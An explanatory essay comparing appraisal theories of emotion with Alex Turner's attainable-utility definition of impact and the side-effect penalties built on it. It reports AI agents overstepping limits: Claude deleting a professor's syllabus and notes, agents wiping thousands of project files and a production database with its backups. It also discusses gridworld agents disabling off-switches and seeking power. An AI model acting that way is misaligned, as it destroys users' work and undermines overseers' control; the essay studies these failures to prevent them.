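# What appraisal theories of emotion suggest about measuring harm from AI side effects

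## AI side effects and the way people judge events

Appraisal theories of emotion are psychological theories that say people's feelings about an event depend on how they appraise it. An appraisal is an evaluation, often fast and automatic, of what the event means for the person, such as whether it helps or hinders something they want and whether they can do anything about it. AI safety researchers face a related problem. A side effect is a change an AI system causes that its task did not call for, and researchers who want to prevent harmful side effects need a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones. In 2019 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed measuring an event by how it changes people's ability to achieve their goals. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge much the same thing, so there is a good deal of evidence to check the proposal against.

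### A deleted syllabus

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. Claude was able to change the files on his computer. While Baude was at lunch, Claude deleted the syllabus for the course he was teaching that semester, along with a year of class notes.

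Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account. A message from Claude listed the losses before Baude had noticed them: the final fall 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Claude had found one wrong page reference and failed to fix it. In the same message, Claude asked whether Baude could recover the files through Dropbox, a file-storage service, or wanted Claude to try. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* used another of Claude's messages in its headline: "You're right to be angry." Baude recovered everything from Dropbox. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to November 4 and notes that the recovery worked because Dropbox keeps its own version history, which Claude could not touch.

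The number of files deleted can be a poor measure of harm, though it is the easiest to use. Cross also relates a developer's unverified account of a Claude coding agent that was told to change only a test copy but deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds. By file count, that loss is far larger than Baude's. But a software project can contain thousands of files that a developer could regenerate with one command, while a teacher may need a single syllabus that same afternoon.

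Another answer goes by felt impact, which is how big a deal an event seems to the person it happens to. For Baude, this was presumably large when he read the message and much smaller once the files were back. A different answer goes by the actual change in ability, which is the change in what a person can achieve, whether or not the person notices it. This change was slight for Baude, perhaps some lost time, because Dropbox held copies throughout. The two answers would have differed greatly during the minutes in which he did not know whether the copies were good.

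Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of a small software company called PocketOS. It took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider, and the same call deleted the backups. The two deletions look much alike on a disk, but they differ in what the owners could do next.

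### Turner's proposal

Turner proposed that an event's impact on a person is the change it makes in that person's ability to get what they want. He called this ability attainable utility, meaning how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its present situation if it acts well. He published the idea under the name TurnTrout in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of illustrated posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The sequence covers what impact is, then how agents affect one another, and finally how to restrain the impact of an AI system. Turner also wrote his definition as a formula, but he argued for it by imagining strange events and asking how big a deal each one was, and to whom.

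One of these events takes place on Pebblia, the home of the Pebblehoarders, robots that value collections of pebbles. Turner adapted them from a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder knows is worthless. This is a catastrophe for the robots. A human who hears the news might wonder how the robots will behave from now on, but the loss of the pebbles doesn't matter to humans.

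The Iniron example reverses the roles. News arrives that someone is torturing humans on Iniron, a planet far from Earth. This is terrible news to humans but not to a Pebblehoarder, because no pebbles are at stake. When an asteroid hits Earth, the reaction depends heavily on location. The impact is a disaster for anyone on the planet, including Pebblehoarders, because robots destroyed by it could no longer hoard pebbles. Pebblehoarders at home on Pebblia would not mind.

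Turner concluded that impact has two components. Value impact matters to agents with goals like one's own, as the torture on Iniron matters to humans. Objective impact matters to almost any agent in the same position, whatever its goals, as the asteroid does to everyone on Earth. Most ordinary events have both. For example, someone who gets a promotion may value the new post for its own sake, and the extra money is useful for nearly any goal.

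The next post, Turner's *Deducing Impact* (2019), gives two more examples. A traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. News that the sun will not explode would be enormous to people who had grown up expecting it to, but would have no impact on everyone else, because they already expected the sun to survive. The size of an event's impact therefore depends on a baseline, the state of affairs against which one compares the world after the event.

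Turner used his last group of examples to argue against the view that impact depends on how much the world changes. Much of the earlier work on side effects had started from that view, and its stock example was a robot that knocks over a vase. Turner asked readers to imagine something jumbling stars that nobody will ever be able to reach. The physical change is vast, but it matters to no one. He also asked them to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. He predicted that the bonus would feel just as big as it does to someone who knows about molecules. If so, people's sense of how big an event is does not depend on a detailed physical description of the world.

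These examples make the rival view hard to hold as an account of why things seem important, but they are weak evidence about human psychology in general. Turner acknowledged this. He had shown the first part of the sequence to about 20 people and quizzed friends to check their intuitions, and he allowed that some of the conclusions might hold only for people like him. An experimenter would also worry that the way he put the question to readers would lead them to look for one simple answer. *Deducing Impact* gave them fifteen minutes to work out why some things seem like big deals, after telling them that a solution existed, that one everyday sentence could express it, and that it would cover every case so far.

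Even so, not everyone who did the exercise found the same answer. One reader decided that a big deal is whatever feels surprising. Another imagined someone learning that an alien planet is gone. Nobody could have influenced the planet, and its joys and sufferings cancelled out exactly by the reader's own moral standards. The loss makes nothing the person wants easier or harder to get, but the reader wrote that it still feels like a big deal. Turner answered that to him it did not feel impactful at all, only like learning a new fact. A third reader described a taxi driver who has no preference among destinations, but whose plans for the next half hour change completely when the passenger gives an address. The reader wanted to call that impact and Turner did not. Introspection can't take these exchanges further, because each person reports something different and neither can check the other's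 report.

It is also unclear how much the proposal asserts. When one reader worried that it was close to a tautology, Turner agreed but replied that earlier writers on impact had overlooked it. If he is only defining "impact" as a change in attainable utility, no experiment can count against him. But in the same discussion he also asserted that people feel impacted when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want, and this claim about human minds could be false.

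### Appraisal theory

Magda Arnold gave appraisal its modern role in psychology with *Emotion and Personality* in 1960. She wanted to explain why the same object frightens one person and delights another. She argued that between perceiving a thing and feeling something about it, a person judges it as good or bad for them. She thought this judgment was immediate and intuitive rather than deliberate. It also took in whether the thing was present or still to come, and how easy it would be to attain or avoid. Her attention to ease of attainment is close to Turner's idea of attainable utility, which came almost sixty years later.

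In the early 1960s, Richard Lazarus and his colleagues tested this idea by showing people a distressing film of a ritual operation on adolescent boys with different soundtracks. One commentary dwelt on the pain, one played it down, and one took the detached tone of an anthropologist. Viewers who heard the reassuring or detached version showed less bodily stress, measured by the skin's electrical conductance. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the difference had to come from how people interpreted them.

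Lazarus went on to distinguish primary from secondary appraisal. Primary appraisal concerns what an event means for a person's goals. For example, a woman on her way to a job interview reaches the station and learns that the railway has canceled her train. Goal relevance is how much is at stake for her. It is high in her case and close to zero for a man on the same platform with nothing to do until evening. Goal congruence, which some authors call goal conduciveness, is whether the event helps or hinders her goals. The cancellation hinders her, unless she was dreading the interview and hoping for an excuse, in which case she welcomes it.

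Secondary appraisal concerns who is responsible and what she can do. She will probably be angry with the railway if she blames it, but she is more likely to feel guilty if she missed an earlier train by oversleeping. She also judges how much control she has over the event or its consequences. She cannot bring back the train, but she may still be able to find a taxi or persuade the employer to move the interview. Her problem-focused coping potential is her sense that she can deal with the situation itself, and her emotion-focused coping potential is her sense that she can bear the disappointment or calm herself down. Someone may be high in one and low in the other.

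"Primary" and "secondary" are misleading names, as Lazarus came to think. They suggest that one judgment comes before the other or matters more, and he meant neither. The woman may think of the taxi before she realizes how late she will be.

In the 1980s, several psychologists tried to identify which appraisals go with which emotions. Ira Roseman proposed that a few judgments, including whether an event fits the person's motives and who or what caused it, combine to produce particular emotions. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked 16 students to recall times they had felt each of 15 emotions and to rate those experiences on a range of questions. Six dimensions, including pleasantness, certainty and responsibility, distinguished most of the emotions. Klaus Scherer proposed that people check events in a fixed order, starting with whether an event is new or relevant and ending with whether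 it fits their standards for themselves and their society. The lists differ in length and wording, but nearly all include goals, coping and responsibility in some form.

Turner and appraisal theorists both hold that an event's importance depends on how it relates to somebody's goals. In Turner's example of the late commuter, how much a traffic jam matters depends on whom it affects. Turner uses a single quantity, attainable utility, which is what someone can achieve if they act well. It already includes the person's ability to cope, so if the commuter can easily get a taxi, her attainable utility has barely fallen. Appraisal theorists separate the setback from the means of dealing with it, and they treat blame as a further judgment, which Turner's definition does not include.

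Appraisal researchers have also mostly tried to explain why a person feels anger in one case and sadness or fear in another, while Turner wanted to know how big a deal something is. An appraisal that strongly distinguishes anger from sadness may explain little about the intensity of either, so findings about the kind of emotion do not automatically apply to felt impact.

### Three claims in one proposal

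Turner's proposal, with the use he wanted to make of it, runs together three claims that need different kinds of support:

- **Descriptive:** felt impact follows the perceived change in attainable utility.
- **Normative:** harm to a person is loss of attainable utility.
- **Design:** limiting such changes makes AI systems safer.

A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, someone might think that how big a deal an event seems to people matches its effect on their prospects quite well, and still hold that a humiliation that takes no opportunities from the victim is a harm.

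The descriptive claim is about what goes on in people when something happens to them, so psychologists can test it directly. An experimenter can change what participants believe about their chances of getting something they want, keep the rest of the situation fixed, and see whether their reactions change to match. Such studies can also look for the exceptions that Turner's readers thought they had found, such as events that seem big though no one's prospects have changed. Researchers have since measured how closely feelings follow goal congruence and examined whether the pattern holds outside the Western student samples used in much of the early work. The word "perceived" is essential to the claim. One of Turner's examples was a person in a maze who can no longer reach the goal. The person feels a setback only after understanding the maze well enough to realize this.

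The same example shows why psychology bears only indirectly on the normative claim. The person in the maze has lost the goal before feeling anything, and most people would say that the harm, if there is one, has already occurred. So the absence of distress does not prove the absence of harm, and a survey of feelings cannot by itself settle what harm is. Psychologists can show what people react to, though, and some of their findings challenge the definition. Suppose that people consistently treat a loss through someone's carelessness as worse than an equal loss through bad luck. A defender of the normative claim then has to argue either that they are mistaken about the size of the harm or that they are reacting to something other than harm. Either reply could be right. Distress also poses a problem for the definition. If Baude spent ten minutes believing that his notes were gone for good,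 those minutes were unpleasant even if Dropbox still had a copy, and perhaps they should count for something.

Much also depends on what it means to want something, which Turner had not worked out in detail when a reader asked him about it. He did consider permanently losing the ability to enjoy things while keeping the drive to pursue them. He thought this would be terrible but not the worst possible loss, because he also has preferences about the world beyond his own enjoyment. Someone who cared mainly about enjoyment would presumably consider the loss worse. On the normative claim, then, the size of a harm depends on which of a person's wants are counted, and that is partly an ethical question.

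Psychology has very little bearing on the design claim. Turner's case for it rests on the conjecture that most goals give a capable agent reason to gather power, which leaves other agents less able to get what they want. Determining whether a penalty on changes in attainable utility removes that incentive requires mathematics and tests on AI systems. For very capable systems, Turner came to favor penalizing the agent for increasing its own ability to achieve its goal, a calculation that doesn't involve anyone's feelings. He said explicitly that he wanted a usable impact measure and that any discovery about human universals would be a bonus. Some protections require no theory of impact. After the Baude case, Cross advised giving an agent write access only to the files its task requires and keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them. Psychology would become relevant to the design if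 developers trained a penalty on people's ratings of how bad various side effects are, because the system would then learn to avoid whatever those ratings track, which might not be lost ability.

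## How impact is calculated as a change in attainable goals

Turner's definition borrows its central quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In that field, a goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number for how good it is. The attainable utility of a goal is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the best course of action open to it. Researchers also call this the optimal value, and they write it as

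$$V_R^*(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present situation, $R$ is the reward function, and $s_t$ is the situation the agent has reached after $t$ steps. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing what to do in every situation, and the maximum is the value under the best policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The impact of an event is $V_R^*$ after the event minus $V_R^*$ in the baseline.

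Suppose an AI agent is tidying a shared drive and deletes a researcher's data a week before a deadline. Meeting the deadline is worth 100 to her and missing it is worth 0. With the data, her best plan gives her a 0.9 chance of meeting it, so her attainable utility is 90. Without the data, her best plan is to collect a smaller dataset in a hurry, which gives her a 0.5 chance. Her attainable utility falls to 50, so the impact is a loss of 40.

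If the agent deletes the same files but she can have the data restored from a backup, she loses only a day. Her chance is then 0.85 and the impact is a loss of 5. She could still collect new data, but the formula uses only the better of the two plans, so the impact already reflects her means of coping.

The formula does not specify how much knowledge to assume the researcher has, so anyone calculating her actual change in ability has to decide. If she does not know about the backup, she will believe that she has lost 40. Her actual loss is 5 if she finds out in time and 40 if she does not, because she cannot use a backup she does not know about.

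### The taxi driver and the planet again

The readers' two counterexamples come from the discussion under Turner's post *Attainable Utility Theory* (2019), and adding numbers makes their objection clearer. Suppose every trip pays the taxi driver $20. Before the passenger speaks, the driver's best plan is to go wherever the passenger asks, which is worth $20. Once the passenger gives an address, the best plan is a particular route, also worth $20. The impact is therefore zero, however much the address changes the driver's plans.

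The reader objected that asking "how well" people can get what they want assumes a single scale from worse to better. Some changes in a life don't fit on such a scale, and the reader thought "This is my life now" described them better. This seems to me a real weakness of the definition.

Moving a person into a quite different job of equal value to them would count as no impact, though many people in that position would disagree.

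The destroyed planet also scores zero. The reader who proposed it suggested that the feeling of impact is a proxy for effects on our values and our ability to achieve them, and that a contrived case can trigger the feeling without any such effect. If so, Turner may be right about the feeling's purpose but wrong about when people have it. Turner did not share the feeling. He replied that readers could probably find edge cases using their own understanding of the emotion he meant, and that he would struggle to clarify it without access to their emotions. But then no reported feeling can count against the definition until someone specifies which feeling is meant without relying on the definition itself.

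Turner admits that his claim is "tautological", which raises the same difficulty. As evidence that other researchers had nonetheless missed the point, he cited a blog post about a rival measure, whose first paragraph described disruption to the agent's environment. A tautology can direct researchers to a better quantity to measure, but it isn't evidence that people's feelings follow that quantity.

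### From the definition to a penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a training method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The first term, $R(s,a)$, is the reward the designer specified for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The designer also lists auxiliary goals, which the agent is not asked to pursue. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility of the $i$th auxiliary goal if the agent takes action $a$ now and then pursues that goal as well as it can. $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The upper sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The vertical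 bars mean that gains and losses count equally. Dividing by the lower sum turns the total into a proportion, which is necessary because the units of reward are arbitrary. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task reward.

Suppose the agent tidying the drive has two auxiliary goals, summarizing the researcher's data and maximizing free space, and each is worth 10 if it waits. Deleting the data lowers the first to 0 and raises the second to 12, so the proportion is (10 + 2)/20, or 0.6. Sorting the files into folders changes each value by 1, for a proportion of 0.1. The designer has carelessly set the task reward at 1 for deleting and 0.6 for sorting, because deletion leaves the drive tidier. The agent's scores then depend on the weight:

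| Weight $\lambda$ | Delete the data | Sort the files | Do nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | Deletes |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | Sorts |
| 10 | −5.00 | −0.40 | 0 | Nothing |

With a weight of 2, the penalty corrects the designer's mistake. But the researcher's loss of 40 does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

AUP grew out of an earlier measure called relative reachability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, started from a problem with penalizing irreversible actions. If an agent receives the maximum penalty whenever it cannot get back to the baseline state, it loses as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their measure instead takes every possible state of the world and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

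$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{reach}(s',x) - \text{reach}(s,x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline state and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99. If deleting a file puts that state 21 steps away, because the agent must first restore a backup, its reachability drops to about 0.81, or to 0 if there is no backup.

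Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas AUP also counts gains. Relative reachability also weights all states equally, so an arrangement of folders that nobody wants matters as much as one that contains the researcher's data. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people value some states far more than others and suggested learning the weights from human feedback. AUP replaces states with goals, which can be as narrow or as broad as the designer likes. If each goal is to reach one particular state, AUP is close to relative reachability.

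### Three baselines

Both measures need a baseline, and a badly chosen one gives the agent a reason to behave strangely. An agent with a starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent is changing things. But in a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Eating the dish would put the starting state out of reach, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. On the shared drive, such an agent might restore drafts that a colleague had deleted on purpose.

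The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent no longer interferes with the customer's meal, but a different problem appears when the task is to prevent something. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

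AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. AUP penalizes the agent once for saving the vase, at the step when it does so, and the agent then has no reason to undo the rescue. Because some effects take time, the agent also has to simulate what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and what would follow if it did nothing from the start.

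Even this baseline has faults. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that none of the existing baselines permits useful offsetting while preventing the harmful kind. They also pointed out that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash.

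The choice of baseline matters just as much for a person's attainable utility. If the researcher's disk was going to fail that night anyway, her baseline is 50 rather than 90, and the deletion caused her no loss. People may judge a loss against other reference points, such as what they expected or what they feel entitled to.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. In most of these worlds, it earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. Causing the side effect took 2 points off a score that the agent never saw. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions, so none of them specified the side effect.

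The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
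| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, no simulation of later effects | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The full version passed all five tests, but these results are better evidence for its baseline and for penalizing gains than for attainable utility itself, because Turner and his coauthors expected relative reachability to pass them too if it had the same two features. More surprisingly, the agent needed very few auxiliary goals. Five random ones were enough in the crate world, which the researchers took as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others.

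A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns unrelated to the task. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number, and this time the only auxiliary goal was to make that number large.

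Compared with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the AUP agent had 28% of the side effects on the easiest building task and about three-quarters on a removal task. On a harder building task, it had 63% of the side effects but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the reward. Adding auxiliary goals did not help as it had in the gridworlds, and agents with four or eight did surprisingly badly. The researchers could not explain why. They tested the agents in the environments used for training, so the main comparison shows little about how the agents would behave in new ones.

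The researchers also tested a cruder penalty that counted how many cells differed from the start. On two tasks it prevented more side effects than AUP, but it always earned less reward, and on the fourth task it usually earned none. Its success at preventing side effects is unsurprising, because the researchers also measured side effects by physical change. SafeLife has no inhabitants whose prospects could change, so the experiment could not show whether AUP protects anyone's ability to get what they want.

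### Adjusting the weight during use

The weight $\lambda$ was a weak point in all this work. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when $\lambda$ was too high. A common way to choose $\lambda$ is to start high and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warned that a designer doing this may jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it causes harm. In the shared-drive example, a designer who tried 10 and then 0.5 would miss the value that works.

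Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent is working. They kept the form of the AUP penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and their scores for a cautious default action. After each step, the system updates the weight:

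$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustments. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.10, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in ten is a full violation and the rest are harmless. Overman and Bayati proved that the average harm settles at or below $\alpha$ regardless of how the situations arise, provided that the default action is always harmless and the overseers always score other actions differently from it.

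One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5. With a target of 10%, they were 10.9% and 49.0, and with a target of 15%, they were 12.7% and 55.5. The method also stayed close to its targets on software-repair tasks, where weaker models reviewed a stronger model's code.

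This largely removes the guesswork about the weight, but someone must still supply the measure of harm. In MACHIAVELLI, a language model counted violations in the benchmark's own categories, such as deception and betrayal. Nobody calculated a change in attainable utility, and the overseers' scores need not measure what anyone is able to do. The system also becomes more cautious only after it has observed harm, so the researcher might have to lose data before the weight rises. Overman and Bayati acknowledged that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

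### Gaps between the definition and the algorithm

Turner defined impact as a change in people's ability to get what they want, but AUP measures change in the AI system's own ability. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) called such measures "indexical" because they depend on who is doing the measuring. Suppose the agent moves the researcher's data to an archive that only the agent can open. The agent can still summarize the data almost as easily as before, so the penalty is close to zero even though the researcher has lost 40.

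AUP measures the agent's ability because its designers assumed that people will specify the task badly at first and correct it later, and they wanted the agent to remain able to do what people turn out to want. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, modeled this as a game in which a person reveals the true goal later. They proved that the best strategy until then is to trade off expected reward against the agent's ability to achieve a range of plausible goals. An agent that follows this strategy stays useful to its designers, but other people benefit only to the extent that whatever would hamper the agent would also hamper them, as broken factory equipment would. Naiff and Goel argued that this link weakens as agents become more powerful, because a powerful agent can do great damage and still have ways to achieve its own goals.

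The second difference is that AUP also penalizes gains. An agent that expects people to switch it off can do far more if it prevents them, and a penalty only on losses gives it no reason not to. This is why the losses-only version failed the off-switch test. But penalizing gains also discourages help. If the agent found a missing file that raised the researcher's chance from 0.9 to 0.95, she would be better off by 5, yet the agent could be penalized. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant's AI system that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide and has an incentive not to use it. Counting both gains and losses is reasonable for a definition of impact, because good news can also be a big deal, but a measure of harm has to distinguish between them. Penalizing gains also may not contain the agent, since it could build a second agent to act on its behalf, and the penalty covers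 only what the first can do.

AUP's auxiliary goals can also be random, while the definition concerns the goals that people have. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, described the use of random goals as a hope that an agent that stays able to pursue them will also stay able to pursue the correct one. This is most plausible for what he had earlier called objective impact, since an explosion in a factory is bad for nearly any goal. It is much less plausible for value impact, since the researcher's dataset may be useful only for her goal, which a random list is unlikely to include. Lindner and colleagues made a similar point about the chemical plant, where a system penalized only for the mass of its waste will prefer a small amount of poison to a larger amount of oxygen.

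Some researchers have proposed scoring people's abilities directly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham defined power as the ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals, and proposed that AI systems should aim to increase an overall measure of human power that gives extra weight to people who have little of it. Evan Ellis and colleagues took a narrower approach in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained coding assistants to write the predictable parts of a program and hand back control where the programmer has a real decision to make.

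Ellis and colleagues drew on empowerment, an older measure of how reliably an agent's actions determine what happens next. It does not require a list of goals, but it doesn't account for which options a person has. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that empowerment could stay the same if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. Likewise, it might stay the same if the researcher had as many files to work with as before but none of the ones she needs by the deadline. To calculate her loss of 40, a system would have to know that she uses the drive, what she is trying to finish, and what else she could do once the data is gone.

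## Goal congruence as a predictor and cause of emotion

The researcher whose data an AI agent deleted can tell without a formula that the loss is bad, and roughly how bad. In most versions of appraisal theory, goal relevance determines how intense an emotion is, and goal congruence determines whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. If she had submitted her paper the day before, the loss would have been less relevant to her goals and might barely have upset her.

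Turner's definition matches appraisal theory most closely in how it combines both judgments into a single number. The researcher loses 40 because meeting the deadline is worth 100 to her and her chance of meeting it falls by 0.4. The deadline's value corresponds to goal relevance, and the fall in her chances corresponds to goal congruence. If nothing is at stake, or if her chances stay the same, the impact is zero.

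The fit is not exact. Suppose the agent deletes one minor file and her chance of meeting the deadline falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. The deadline matters as much as before, but the impact is now 1. If goal relevance meant only the importance of the goal, and it alone set the intensity of emotion, she would be as upset about the minor file as about losing everything. Few theorists would accept that, and some define goal relevance to avoid it. Scherer, for instance, asks whether the event has consequences for the person's needs or goals. Other researchers ask people how important the event is to them, which is close to asking how big a deal it is. Even if that rating correlated strongly with emotion, we would learn very little about why the event seemed important.

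### Evidence from 309 studies

*Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined the results of 309 studies from 251 journal articles and dissertations. In a typical study, people recall or imagine an event, or report on something happening to them, and rate how they appraise it and how they feel. The studies yielded 2,634 effect sizes covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Yeo and Ong expressed each effect size as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two ratings have no linear relationship.

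Theorists had predicted many of these relationships. Yeo and Ong found that 75.0% of the predicted relationships were statistically significant, with a mean r of .33. That is a respectable correlation in psychology, but it means an appraisal accounts for only about 11% of the variation in an emotion. Yeo and Ong also highlighted many relationships that nobody had predicted, and these were almost as strong, with a mean r of .27. This is probably because good events tend to get favorable ratings on many appraisals at once, so almost any favorable judgment goes with almost any pleasant feeling. That is a problem for theorists who want to distinguish anger from guilt, but it matters less to Turner, who needs only a link between the size of the reaction and the change in prospects.

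The table gives the results for the two goal appraisals. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant.

| Emotion | Goal congruence (r) | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Goal relevance (r) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | .56 | .34 to .72 | 12 | .14* | 10 |
| Pride | .48 | .16 to .71 | 5 | .15 | 4 |
| Anger | −.31 | −.39 to −.23 | 21 | .25 | 23 |
| Anxiety | −.31 | −.40 to −.22 | 18 | .15 | 17 |
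| Sadness | −.31 | −.53 to −.05 | 9 | .32 | 11 |
| Guilt | −.29 | −.43 to −.14 | 6 | .06* | 11 |
| Fear | −.11* | −.28 to .05 | 8 | .27 | 13 |

People felt more joy and pride when events suited their goals, and more anger, anxiety, sadness and guilt when events did not. Fear is the exception, perhaps partly because it concerns things that have not happened yet, so a frightened person may still rate the present situation as fairly consistent with what they want. Ratings of threat, which also concern the future, had a correlation of .47 with fear. But this focus on the future can't fully explain the exception, because anxiety shares it and had a correlation of −.31 with goal congruence. Attainable utility ought to account for fear better than the usual rating of goal congruence does, because a credible danger lowers what a person can expect to achieve before anything has gone wrong.

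Yeo and Ong found a positive correlation of .32 between goal congruence and hope, which also contradicted some theorists' predictions. They had expected people to feel more hope when a situation was inconsistent with their goals, since there is little need to hope when all is well. A single rating of goal congruence may be too crude here. Someone waiting for medical test results can be worse off than last month and still have good prospects, and it isn't obvious which of these a rating of the "situation" reflects.

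If goal relevance sets intensity, it should correlate positively with every emotion, pleasant or unpleasant. It mostly did, and people also felt less bored when more was at stake (−.26). The weak result for joy counts less against this than it seems to, because many of the important events in a mixed set will be bad, and people don't feel joy about those. The prediction is that importance and helpfulness multiply, as the 100 and the 0.4 do in the researcher's case. Yeo and Ong did not test this, because they calculated a separate correlation for each appraisal.

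The results also vary widely around these averages. For the seven emotions in the table, between 84% and 99% of the variation in the goal congruence results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Given the spread Yeo and Ong reported, the true correlation between goal congruence and anger in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −.6 to .1, and the correlation for joy anywhere from about −.3 to .9. The results may vary partly because researchers have measured quite different things as "goal congruence". Yeo and Ong's examples of items include whether the conditions of a person's pay will hinder their achievements and whether an employee will be more satisfied after a performance review.

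Missing results are another concern. Yeo and Ong left out 420 reports that lacked the necessary statistics, more than they included. They also tested for the lopsided pattern that can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They found no clear sign of it for goal congruence with anger, anxiety or joy, the three emotions in the table with enough studies to test, but they did find it for goal relevance with anger, fear and sadness.

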